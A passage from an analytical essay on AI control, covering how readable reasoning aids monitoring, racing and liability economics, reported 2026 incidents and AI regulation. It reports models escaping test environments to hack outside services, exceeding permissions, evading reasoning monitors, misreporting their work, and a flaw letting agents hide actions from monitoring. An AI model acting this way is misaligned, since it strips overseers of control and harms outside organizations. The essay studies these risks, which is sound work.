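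The more important reply is that control can itself produce warnings, when a company catches its AI attempting something harmful. But the company decides who hears about the attempt. A disaster that harms outsiders is hard to hide, while a company could explain away an attempt that its safeguards stopped, or keep using the system. Harris adds that control may not catch many misaligned systems. Companies could answer much of Kulveit's objection by publishing the attempts they catch, but they have obvious reasons not to.

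People also disagree about how a visible failure would affect caution. One commenter on Wentworth's essay thinks caution would be easier without an escaped AI gathering power and perhaps threatening an attack. Another can imagine an escaped AI that is too weak to win outright frightening people into far more caution than well-functioning control would. A third expects arms-race pressure to outweigh fear.

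After existing safeguards failed to stop its models from hacking into Hugging Face, an outside company, OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training. This is some evidence for Kulveit's premise, but one company's partial pause does not show that a moderate failure would lead the whole industry to slow down.

Harris also considers whether control could backfire because models learn from text about how companies treat AI. A model might come to see itself as an untrusted adversary and behave like one. He does not find this convincing enough to abandon control, but notes that it would be a reason to abandon control entirely rather than do less of it. A commenter doubts that a model this easily influenced would be very useful to developers, and thinks they could easily reduce the risk by being honest with their models about what they suspect.

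### When the reasoning stops being readable

Redwood Research expected hacking ability to rise roughly in step with general ability, but evidence from 2026 suggests that GPT-6 Astra is further ahead in hacking than in research. Forkast reports that the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of the research work it got from the same model. This does not make Astra uncontrollable, since people can presumably still understand what it does, but this kind of imbalance could make control fail before the useful work is done.

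The evidence on readable reasoning changed quickly. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, describes research published by OpenAI in March, in which 13 models mostly could not follow simple instructions about how to write out their reasoning. This was reassuring because a model that cannot control its written reasoning will struggle to hide its plans from a monitor that reads that reasoning.

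By September, OpenAI's models had become harder to monitor. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, could control its written reasoning 16.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for Astra. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning compared with previous models. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, called this monitoring a core part of the company's safety strategy with "no good substitute now".

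OpenAI's *Safety overview* concludes that Astra could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, but most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

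According to Gizmodo, Astra's better behaviour was part of why OpenAI felt confident releasing it. That amounts to using evidence of alignment to make up for weaker control. This is reasonable if Astra is not scheming, but a company that relaxes its standard for control whenever a model seems well-behaved cannot rely on control to protect it from a scheming model.

None of this shows that control has already stopped working. Restrictions on what an AI can reach and checks on what it does still work to some extent when nobody can read its reasoning, and Redwood Research allowed for some unreadable reasoning in its original case. But the trend suggests that control will stop working sooner. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring written reasoning will very probably be unable to do the job that companies now give it. This is one forecast, and OpenAI says it is working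 to preserve readable reasoning.

The trend weakens Wentworth's argument as well as Redwood Research's. If people can no longer catch scheming just by reading what a model writes, scheming becomes a harder problem and he has less reason to set it aside. Control would then be more necessary, but it would also be less effective.

The window could also narrow without any increase in capability. If developers adopted designs that made reasoning harder to read, safeguards that would have worked up to 225 points on Harris's scale might work only up to 210. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a new, more efficient design, and that several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the precedent it sets. They fear that other companies will copy the technique and take it further, until people cannot read any of a model's reasoning steps.

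A developer can avoid this by giving up some efficiency to keep its models' reasoning readable. The work it forgoes counts towards control overhead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead the way towards an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, because even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might".

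## The objection that competition will strip control away

Kokotajlo worries that other companies might go further even if OpenAI holds back, and the same worry applies to control as a whole. Control makes an organization slower or its products more expensive, so rivals that skip it can win customers or finish the next model first. Much of the harm that control prevents would have fallen on outsiders, so the organization gets little in return. Each organization therefore has a reason to relax its control, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

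Proponents of control accept much of this objection. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep developers from meeting a strict safety standard, which is partly why he plans for ten people with a small budget. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion about work that AI agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. A firm that uses such work unchecked keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on others, so skipping the checks becomes "privately rational". Their paper is economic theory. They also think firms could gain an advantage by selling results customers can trust.

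### A game between two firms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two firms each earn $10 billion a year before they pay for control or suffer any failures. Control costs each firm $1 billion a year and, for simplicity, removes all risk of a severe failure. If only one firm drops control, it can work faster and takes $2 billion of business from the other. A firm without control also risks a severe failure, with an expected cost of $1 billion a year to itself, $1 billion to its rival and $3 billion to everyone else. The rival would lose money because customers and regulators would turn against the whole industry.

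| Who keeps control | Firm A earns | Firm B earns | Expected loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $9 billion | $9 billion | $0 |
| Only A | $6 billion | $11 billion | $3 billion |
| Only B | $11 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Neither | $8 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion |

Firms A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by dropping control whatever the other does. If B keeps control, A earns $11 billion by dropping it and $9 billion by keeping it. If B drops control, A earns $8 billion by dropping it too and $6 billion by keeping it. B is in the same position, so both drop control and earn $8 billion each, although each would have earned $9 billion if both had kept it.

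The general version needs four quantities. Let k be the cost of control, g the business that a firm gains by being the only one to drop it, a the expected loss a firm suffers from its own failures, and b the expected loss it suffers from its rival's failures. A firm drops control if

k + g > a,

but both firms would rather that both kept it if

k < a + b.

A firm with no rival would only compare k with a, which is the profit test from the break-even condition. Competition adds g to the cost side. In the example, k and a are both $1 billion, so a firm with no rival would have no financial reason to prefer keeping or dropping control. The entire incentive to drop it comes from the $2 billion of extra business.

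Real firms compete for more than one year, which can make cooperation possible. Suppose each firm keeps control for as long as the other does. A firm that drops it gains $2 billion in the first year but loses $1 billion in every later year, so from the fourth year on it is worse off overall. This arrangement only works if each firm can see whether its rival is using control, which is hard to tell from outside. It also fails if a single year's advantage could settle the competition for good, and some companies seem to think it could. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to take over the work of improving AI.

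### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI, in which only being first matters. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

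A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The model counts only the harm a disaster would do to the teams themselves, and they still cut safety.

The outcome also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each settles on

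s = μ/(en),

or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing its own safety alone. If the teams know everyone's capability, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ/e,

again up to a maximum of 1. The second team can only catch up by being less safe than the leader by the amount Δ. As long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, catching up is not worth the extra risk of disaster. A leader with a lead of 0.2 over a bitter enemy (e = 1) can therefore afford a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

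The table shows the overall chance of disaster that these formulas give when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

A disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams and more hostility between them. Knowing rivals' capabilities also raises the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut back on safety to stay ahead. AI companies publish test results for most of their models, so their situation is probably closer to the one in which rivals know each other's capabilities.

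Doubling μ lowers the risk in the table by exactly as much as halving enmity. A high μ means that differences in capability matter a lot compared with what a team can gain by cutting safety. Control that slows a company only slightly has a similar effect. If dropping control makes a company only 10% faster, talent and computing power will usually decide who wins, and there is less reason to drop it. Research that makes control less burdensome could therefore make a race less dangerous as well as saving companies money.

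### What the argument takes for granted

The argument holds only if control noticeably slows a company down or raises its prices, and if rivals are close enough to take advantage. It also assumes that companies cannot make a binding agreement to keep control, though laws might make one possible. In the race model, the first failure is a final disaster, so nobody can learn from a smaller one and become more careful.

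Customers must also be unable to tell how safe a product is, or not care. A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, suggests that systems may have to be safe in some respects to work well in the real world. This is partly true of AI agents, because customers don't want to buy one that ignores its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned" model. It reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, and Astra never did.

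This suggests that companies do compete on some kinds of safety. But customers have to take OpenAI's word for the result, which is about how well the model behaves, whereas control is meant to work even if the model is only pretending to behave well. Customers also have almost no way to tell how closely a company watches its models during training. Competition probably protects the kinds of safety that make a product better to use much more than it protects other kinds.

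### Five weeks a year

A company that works 10% more slowly than its rivals loses 1.2 months of progress a year, or about five weeks. Epoch AI (2026) found a median stay of about seven weeks at the top of its capability index, which combines results from many tests. If a model that would have led for seven weeks comes out five weeks late, it leads for only two. If the slowdown continues, the losses would add up to the whole seven weeks after about 16 months.

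A company can lose first place on an index without losing its customers, and some rivals are further behind than others. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites another Epoch estimate, that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by about four months. A five-week delay would leave a leading company well ahead of the downloadable models, but could easily put it behind its closest competitor.

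However, a company that uses 10% of its resources for control will not necessarily be 10% slower. Extra computing power and staff usually bring diminishing returns, so the slowdown could be smaller. If progress rose with the square root of resources, the company would slow down by about 5% and lose less than three weeks a year. The slowdown could also be much larger than the share of resources used, because a safeguard that needs hardly any computing power can hold up a whole project if everyone has to wait for it.

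OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring inference (running a model) adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for that inference. This is one of the few published figures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes it as a 20% increase in computing during development, but that would be right only if OpenAI monitored all of that computing. If the monitored work used half of a company's computing power, monitoring it would add 10% to the total. OpenAI also says that the increase varies a lot between kinds of work.

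An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, and eWeek expects the cost to reduce profit margins. Raising prices would be difficult anyway. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September.

Delay is a separate problem, and it will get worse if AI speeds up research. If progress were twice as fast as today, a two-week pause would set a company back by four weeks of progress at today's pace. Companies would also find it harder to prepare safeguards in time. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that new models could develop so quickly that the company might not have time to evaluate and safeguard them.

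### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, in which the leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Giving up a promise about the future is less serious than switching off a safeguard already in use, but this is still the clearest case of competition weakening a company's commitment to safety.

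Both Anthropic and OpenAI became more cautious in the summer, after their models broke into other organizations' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models got out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

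On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the release of Astra began on September 3, 16 days after OpenAI announced the pause.

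OpenAI stopped again later in September, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company contained the incident, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and barred internet access during training. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1.

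In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the replacement is the first public OpenAI model to reach the company's "high" level for speeding up the development of new AI, and that OpenAI expanded its monitoring as a result.

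Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, in which their models got into real organizations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It also moved about 150 engineers to safety and security work. Those engineers would otherwise have done other work for the company, so any time they spent on control counts towards control overhead.

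### What happened to revenue

None of this obviously hurt sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. According to Mowshowitz, the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. Growth did slow sharply, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models, problems with how long the company must keep customers' data for one of them, and strong competition from Astra. He also mentions claims that people use AI less in the summer.

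A pause in training would affect a company's revenue later, because it delays models that the company is not yet selling, but the effect might still come quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a company that fell several months behind would soon have little that customers wanted to buy.

OpenAI paused training twice in the third quarter, yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did worse than OpenAI in those months. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much either. Bloomberg reports that the company was raising money in November at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and that it said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's best model on a test of complex professional work at a fraction of the cost. Nobody knows how much OpenAI would have earned without the pauses, but the company clearly survived them.

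Both companies also have plenty of money to spend on safeguards. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of monitoring. A long delay would be harder for Anthropic to bear because much of its spending is fixed. Under its agreements with SpaceXAI alone, it expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing power from December 2026, whether or not it has a new model to sell. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

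### Restraint after a failure

On an optimistic reading, these events show that companies can hold back even in fierce competition. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, and the company remained a leader. It also seems to have become quicker to stop. The July incident involved break-ins at several outside organizations, whereas in September OpenAI paused over a model's limited access to the internet. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release because of faults it had found in the model.

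A more sceptical view is that companies only hold back after an embarrassing failure, and not for long. OpenAI acted after its models had already hacked other companies, and it acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company changed its practices while it and other leading developers were under increased scrutiny. Anthropic's policy change in February also fits this view, since it weakened the pledge to pause at a time when there was less pressure to be careful.

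The sceptics are right about the timing, but the shortness of the pauses is weaker evidence, because a pause is supposed to end once a company has fixed the problem. It is more worrying that outsiders could not confirm that OpenAI had done so. Earlier in the year, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Reuters reports that they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, three weeks after training had resumed.

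Some of the changes also outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol, and it keeps paying for this after training resumes. An ongoing expense is better evidence of restraint than a pause. But the new rules are only a few months old, and the incidents that prompted them are still fresh. If the competition argument is right, a company will relax them later, when it has gone some time without a failure and a rival is pulling ahead.

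The events of 2026 were also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had failures and slowed down within weeks of each other. In the two-firm game, a firm that keeps control earns $9 billion if its rival does too, but only $6 billion if its rival does not. The companies got some of that benefit without having to agree on anything. It would have been much more impressive if one had accepted a long delay while the other carried on.

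Anthropic does not seem willing to do that. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. Companies list many unlikely risks in these documents, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not unilaterally slow the development of leading models, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. That fits Anthropic's decision in February to make pausing depend on its lead over rivals.

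The shelved release is weaker evidence for a different reason. A model that exceeds its instructions and gives a poor account of its work is a worse product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. The training pauses are better evidence, since customers would not have noticed if OpenAI had kept training, though the company still had an interest in avoiding another public break-in. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic tells investors its brand and finances could suffer if it fails to manage safety risks. In the game, that kind of harm raises *a*, the loss a firm suffers from its own failures, and makes control more attractive.

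Control may eventually require much larger sacrifices than these. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example project would take 15 months, and their plan depends on companies holding off on more powerful systems in the meantime. The research group EleutherAI has modelled whether AI systems will remain cooperative as each generation builds the next. In its model, if cooperative systems often produce uncooperative successors by accident, developers would have to slow down a great deal to recover. The group admits that the model is less rigorous than most academic work, but a delay of a few weeks would clearly not be enough in such a case.

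Competition threatens some parts of control more than others. Monitoring takes mostly money and computing power, and the leading companies have shown that they can pay for it and keep growing. But a delay of many months, or a decision not to build a more powerful model, would use up a lead that is usually only weeks long. No company has yet given up that much while its closest rival kept going.

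## The reply that rules and liability can spread the cost

If a company keeps control of its AI and its closest rival stops doing so, the company pays for the safeguards and also loses customers. Governments could prevent the loss of customers by requiring every rival to keep control, or by making whoever causes a disaster pay for it. Economists often recommend these remedies when a business saves money by putting other people at risk, as a factory does when it dumps waste in a river. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules for AI agents because they fear that reckless companies will otherwise outcompete careful ones.

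### The two-firm game with a law

In the two-firm game, each firm gains $2 billion by dropping control, so both drop it and earn $8 billion each. If a law forces both to keep it, each earns $9 billion. Control still costs each firm $1 billion a year, but neither loses business because of it. The firms may also be able to pass some of the cost on to customers, since no rival can undercut them.

The law only works if breaking it doesn't pay. As before, let k be the cost of control, g the business a firm gains by dropping it, and a the expected loss from the firm's own failures. Let q be the chance that a regulator catches a firm without control, and F the penalty. A firm breaks the law if

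k + g > a + qF.

In the example, the penalty has to average at least $2 billion a year. If regulators catch only one offender in four, they have to fine it $8 billion.

Now suppose there is no such law, but a firm has to compensate outsiders for all the harm its failures cause them. Without control, that harm averages $3 billion a year per firm.

| Who keeps control | Earnings without liability | Earnings with full liability |
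|---|---|---|
| Both | $9 billion each | $9 billion each |
| Only A | A $6 billion, B $11 billion | A $6 billion, B $8 billion |
| Neither | $8 billion each | $5 billion each |

With full liability, each firm earns $1 billion more by keeping control, whatever the other firm does. Liability also leaves it to the firms to find the cheapest safeguards that work, and a regulator may not know what those are.

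Courts may not make a firm pay for everything, however. If h is the expected harm to outsiders and x is the share the firm expects to pay, it keeps control only if

k + g ≤ a + xh.

In the example, x must be at least two thirds. A firm will still drop control if it expects to settle cheaply or thinks nobody will be able to trace the harm to its agents.

### Losses too large to pay

A firm also cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose the $3 billion average comes from a 2% chance each year of a $150 billion loss. A firm with $50 billion could pay at most a third of that before going bankrupt, so it would still gain by dropping control. It would need $100 billion for liability to make control worth keeping.

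The incentive is weaker still for rarer and larger disasters. A 0.3% annual chance of a $1 trillion loss also averages $3 billion a year, but Anthropic's reported $131 billion in cash would cover only 13% of that loss. A company could try to raise the rest by selling shares, but its shares would probably be worth very little by then. No one could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone.

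Liability therefore works best for failures like the break-in at Hugging Face, which are serious but small enough for a company to pay for. It gives the weakest incentive to prevent the catastrophes that are the main reason for AI control.

### Insurance and audits

A government could require companies to insure against losses beyond their own assets. If an insurer charged a firm $3 billion a year for running AI without control and nothing for running it with control, the premium would have the same effect as full liability, but the firm would pay it every year instead of only after a disaster. Few firms would buy that much cover voluntarily, because bankruptcy already protects their owners from the largest losses.

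Nobody has measured how likely a severe failure is, so the insurer would have to set a price without knowing this. One flaw could also produce claims from many customers at once if they all rented the same model. Catalini and colleagues still expect insuring the work of AI agents to become a valuable business, because they think trust will be scarcer than the work.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They have an interest in this argument because the paper promotes their own system for linking each agent to a legally responsible person, but an insurer would need some record of that kind to settle a claim. They also argue that companies can no longer excuse harm by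 calling agents unpredictable, because so many agents have publicly exceeded their instructions that more harm of this kind is foreseeable.

Outside audits could let customers see which companies use control, so fewer would switch to a firm that had dropped it. If audits halved the business a firm gains by dropping control, from $2 billion to $1 billion, the firm would keep control even if it expected to pay for only a third of the harm to outsiders. Audits could also help rivals cooperate, because each could check that the other was still using control.

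An auditor can easily confirm that a company runs a monitor, but finding out whether the monitor would catch a scheming AI is much harder. Auditors will be tempted to use AI for the job, but Catalini and colleagues warn that checking AI with AI can create false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

The rules adopted so far more often require companies to describe their safeguards than specify what those safeguards must be. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the recent laws in California and New York and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois has added outside verification.

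| Measure | What it requires | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems (December 2027 and August 2028) | Human oversight of the system | Agents whose uses the Act does not class as high-risk, and military systems |
| Illinois SB 315 (mostly from 2028) | Following a published safety framework that the developer writes, with a yearly audit | Smaller developers, companies that only use AI, and governments |
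| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | Mainly assessment and disclosure | Developers of models below a computing threshold |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Standards for auditors and their assessments | Companies that do not seek an audit |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Monitoring, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | Every company that has not signed |

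The EU AI Act has the most direct requirement for human oversight, but the requirement covers only high-risk systems and may not apply to many AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as the administration of justice. An agent that writes software inside an AI company could do enormous damage without falling into either category. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary code gives guidance on how to meet them.

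Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, comes closer to requiring control of a developer's own agents. It requires large developers to write, implement and comply with a safety framework that covers the risk of models used inside the company getting around its oversight. But each company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause under this law, as it did in February, so long as it explained why.

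An independent auditor will check every year whether the developer has complied. The bill bars developers from hiring an auditor in which they have a financial interest or making payment depend on the result, although they still choose and pay the auditor. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A sponsor of the bill replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work.

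The Act could also make it harder to hide the warnings that control produces. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that a developer must tell the state within 72 hours if, outside a test, a model deceives the developer to evade control in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public may learn much less, because the Act exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests and provides only for an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2029.

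Most of these duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a computing threshold. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) notes that the duties do not apply to ordinary business users. A 100-person firm that rented enough agents to do the work of 10,000 would therefore have no duty under the Act to control them.

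California's two newer laws are meant to make audits more reliable. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how outside organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law, as CIO Dive describes it, requires a company to hire an auditor.

### The White House accord

On paper, the voluntary accord of September 29 calls for more control than any of the state laws. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and keep them from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team should check that these safeguards work, an outside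 auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should oversee the process.

The accord has no legal force and does not set a common method of testing. President Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In the two-firm game, a promise without a legal penalty changes nothing unless customers or investors punish a firm for breaking it.

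The signatories have since agreed to some deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that after a December 3 meeting, the White House said each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. If they publish what the auditors find, outsiders will be able to judge the accord almost a year before the Illinois audits begin.

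### Fines and a lawsuit

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A firm that gained $2 billion a year by dropping control, as in the two-firm game, would have to commit more than 660 violations a year for the fines to exceed the gain. The $2 billion is hypothetical, but even a small commercial advantage would outweigh a few such fines for a real company. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it, so it does little to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

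A California lawsuit could do more. On November 16, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges the company failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately, endangering the public and breaking the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has found.

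Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. Such a court order would directly require OpenAI to control its own agents, which most of the new laws avoid doing. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If each counted as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000, although a court could count them differently.

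The demand that OpenAI give up its profits from the alleged misconduct matters much more. If a court took away everything a firm gained by dropping control, the firm would have no reason to drop it, however small the fine. But those gains are hard to calculate, and no court has ruled on the case yet.

### Borders, moving targets and large firms

A common requirement does little good if a close rival operates outside it. Developers cannot escape the EU Act just by moving abroad, because it covers systems sold or used in Europe wherever the developer is based. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the three state laws similarly apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states. Governments can therefore regulate companies that want customers in their territory, but not a foreign company that uses its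 best models only for its own research, or a foreign army.

Governments also compete with one another and may weaken their rules to attract or keep AI companies. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it this May while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over the original. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version mainly requires notices and that, according to the privacy group EPIC, it removes many important safety and testing requirements.

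Capability could also outgrow the rules before they take effect. Illinois will begin its audits 18 months after the governor signed the law, whereas Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research and development to leading about a quarter of it in six months. The computing threshold is another weakness, because if developers find ways to build equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous ones will fall below it. Still, the laws will cover more developers without any amendment, since Mondaq reports forecasts that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

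Congress could raise the minimum or prevent states from raising it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting. On November 19, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, which would cover some of the work where control matters most. Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes, but Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January.

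At a December panel on federal and state AI laws, a Utah legislator objected to a provision in a bill that would block state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The head of a technology trade group replied that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies.

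Even a single national rule can favour large firms. If complying costs $5 million a year, it takes 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million but 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes a startup group that called the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement", although the revenue threshold exempts nearly all startups. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They may have wanted a rule that bound their rivals too, as the two-firm game would suggest, but they may also have seen that smaller competitors would find it harder to comply.

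In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the risk of disaster falls when there are fewer teams, so a rule that kept some companies out could reduce the risk even if its audits found nothing. The drawbacks would be higher prices for the public and more power for the remaining companies.

### Oversight of agents built to work alone

Gardhouse and colleagues find the EU Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people, a problem that would remain even if every country adopted the same rules. If the law requires close human supervision, it may remove the reason for using an agent. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one. The approvals would take more than eight hours, so the company would need a full-time supervisor for every agent.

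A law could avoid this by requiring human review only for the riskiest actions. Anthropic already works roughly this way, with an automated monitor that passes only a few cases to people. The cost is manageable, but AI does nearly all the overseeing. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that counts as human oversight, and regulators would have to judge whether the monitor works well. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments currently have the expertise or the money to oversee agents well.

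The difficulty is smaller for control in general than for human approval. Limits on what an agent can access, for example, do not require anyone to watch it. A law could require these limits and let companies choose how to monitor their agents. This would preserve much more of the agents' value than requiring a named person to approve each action, but it would be harder to enforce.

### Agreeing on a pace

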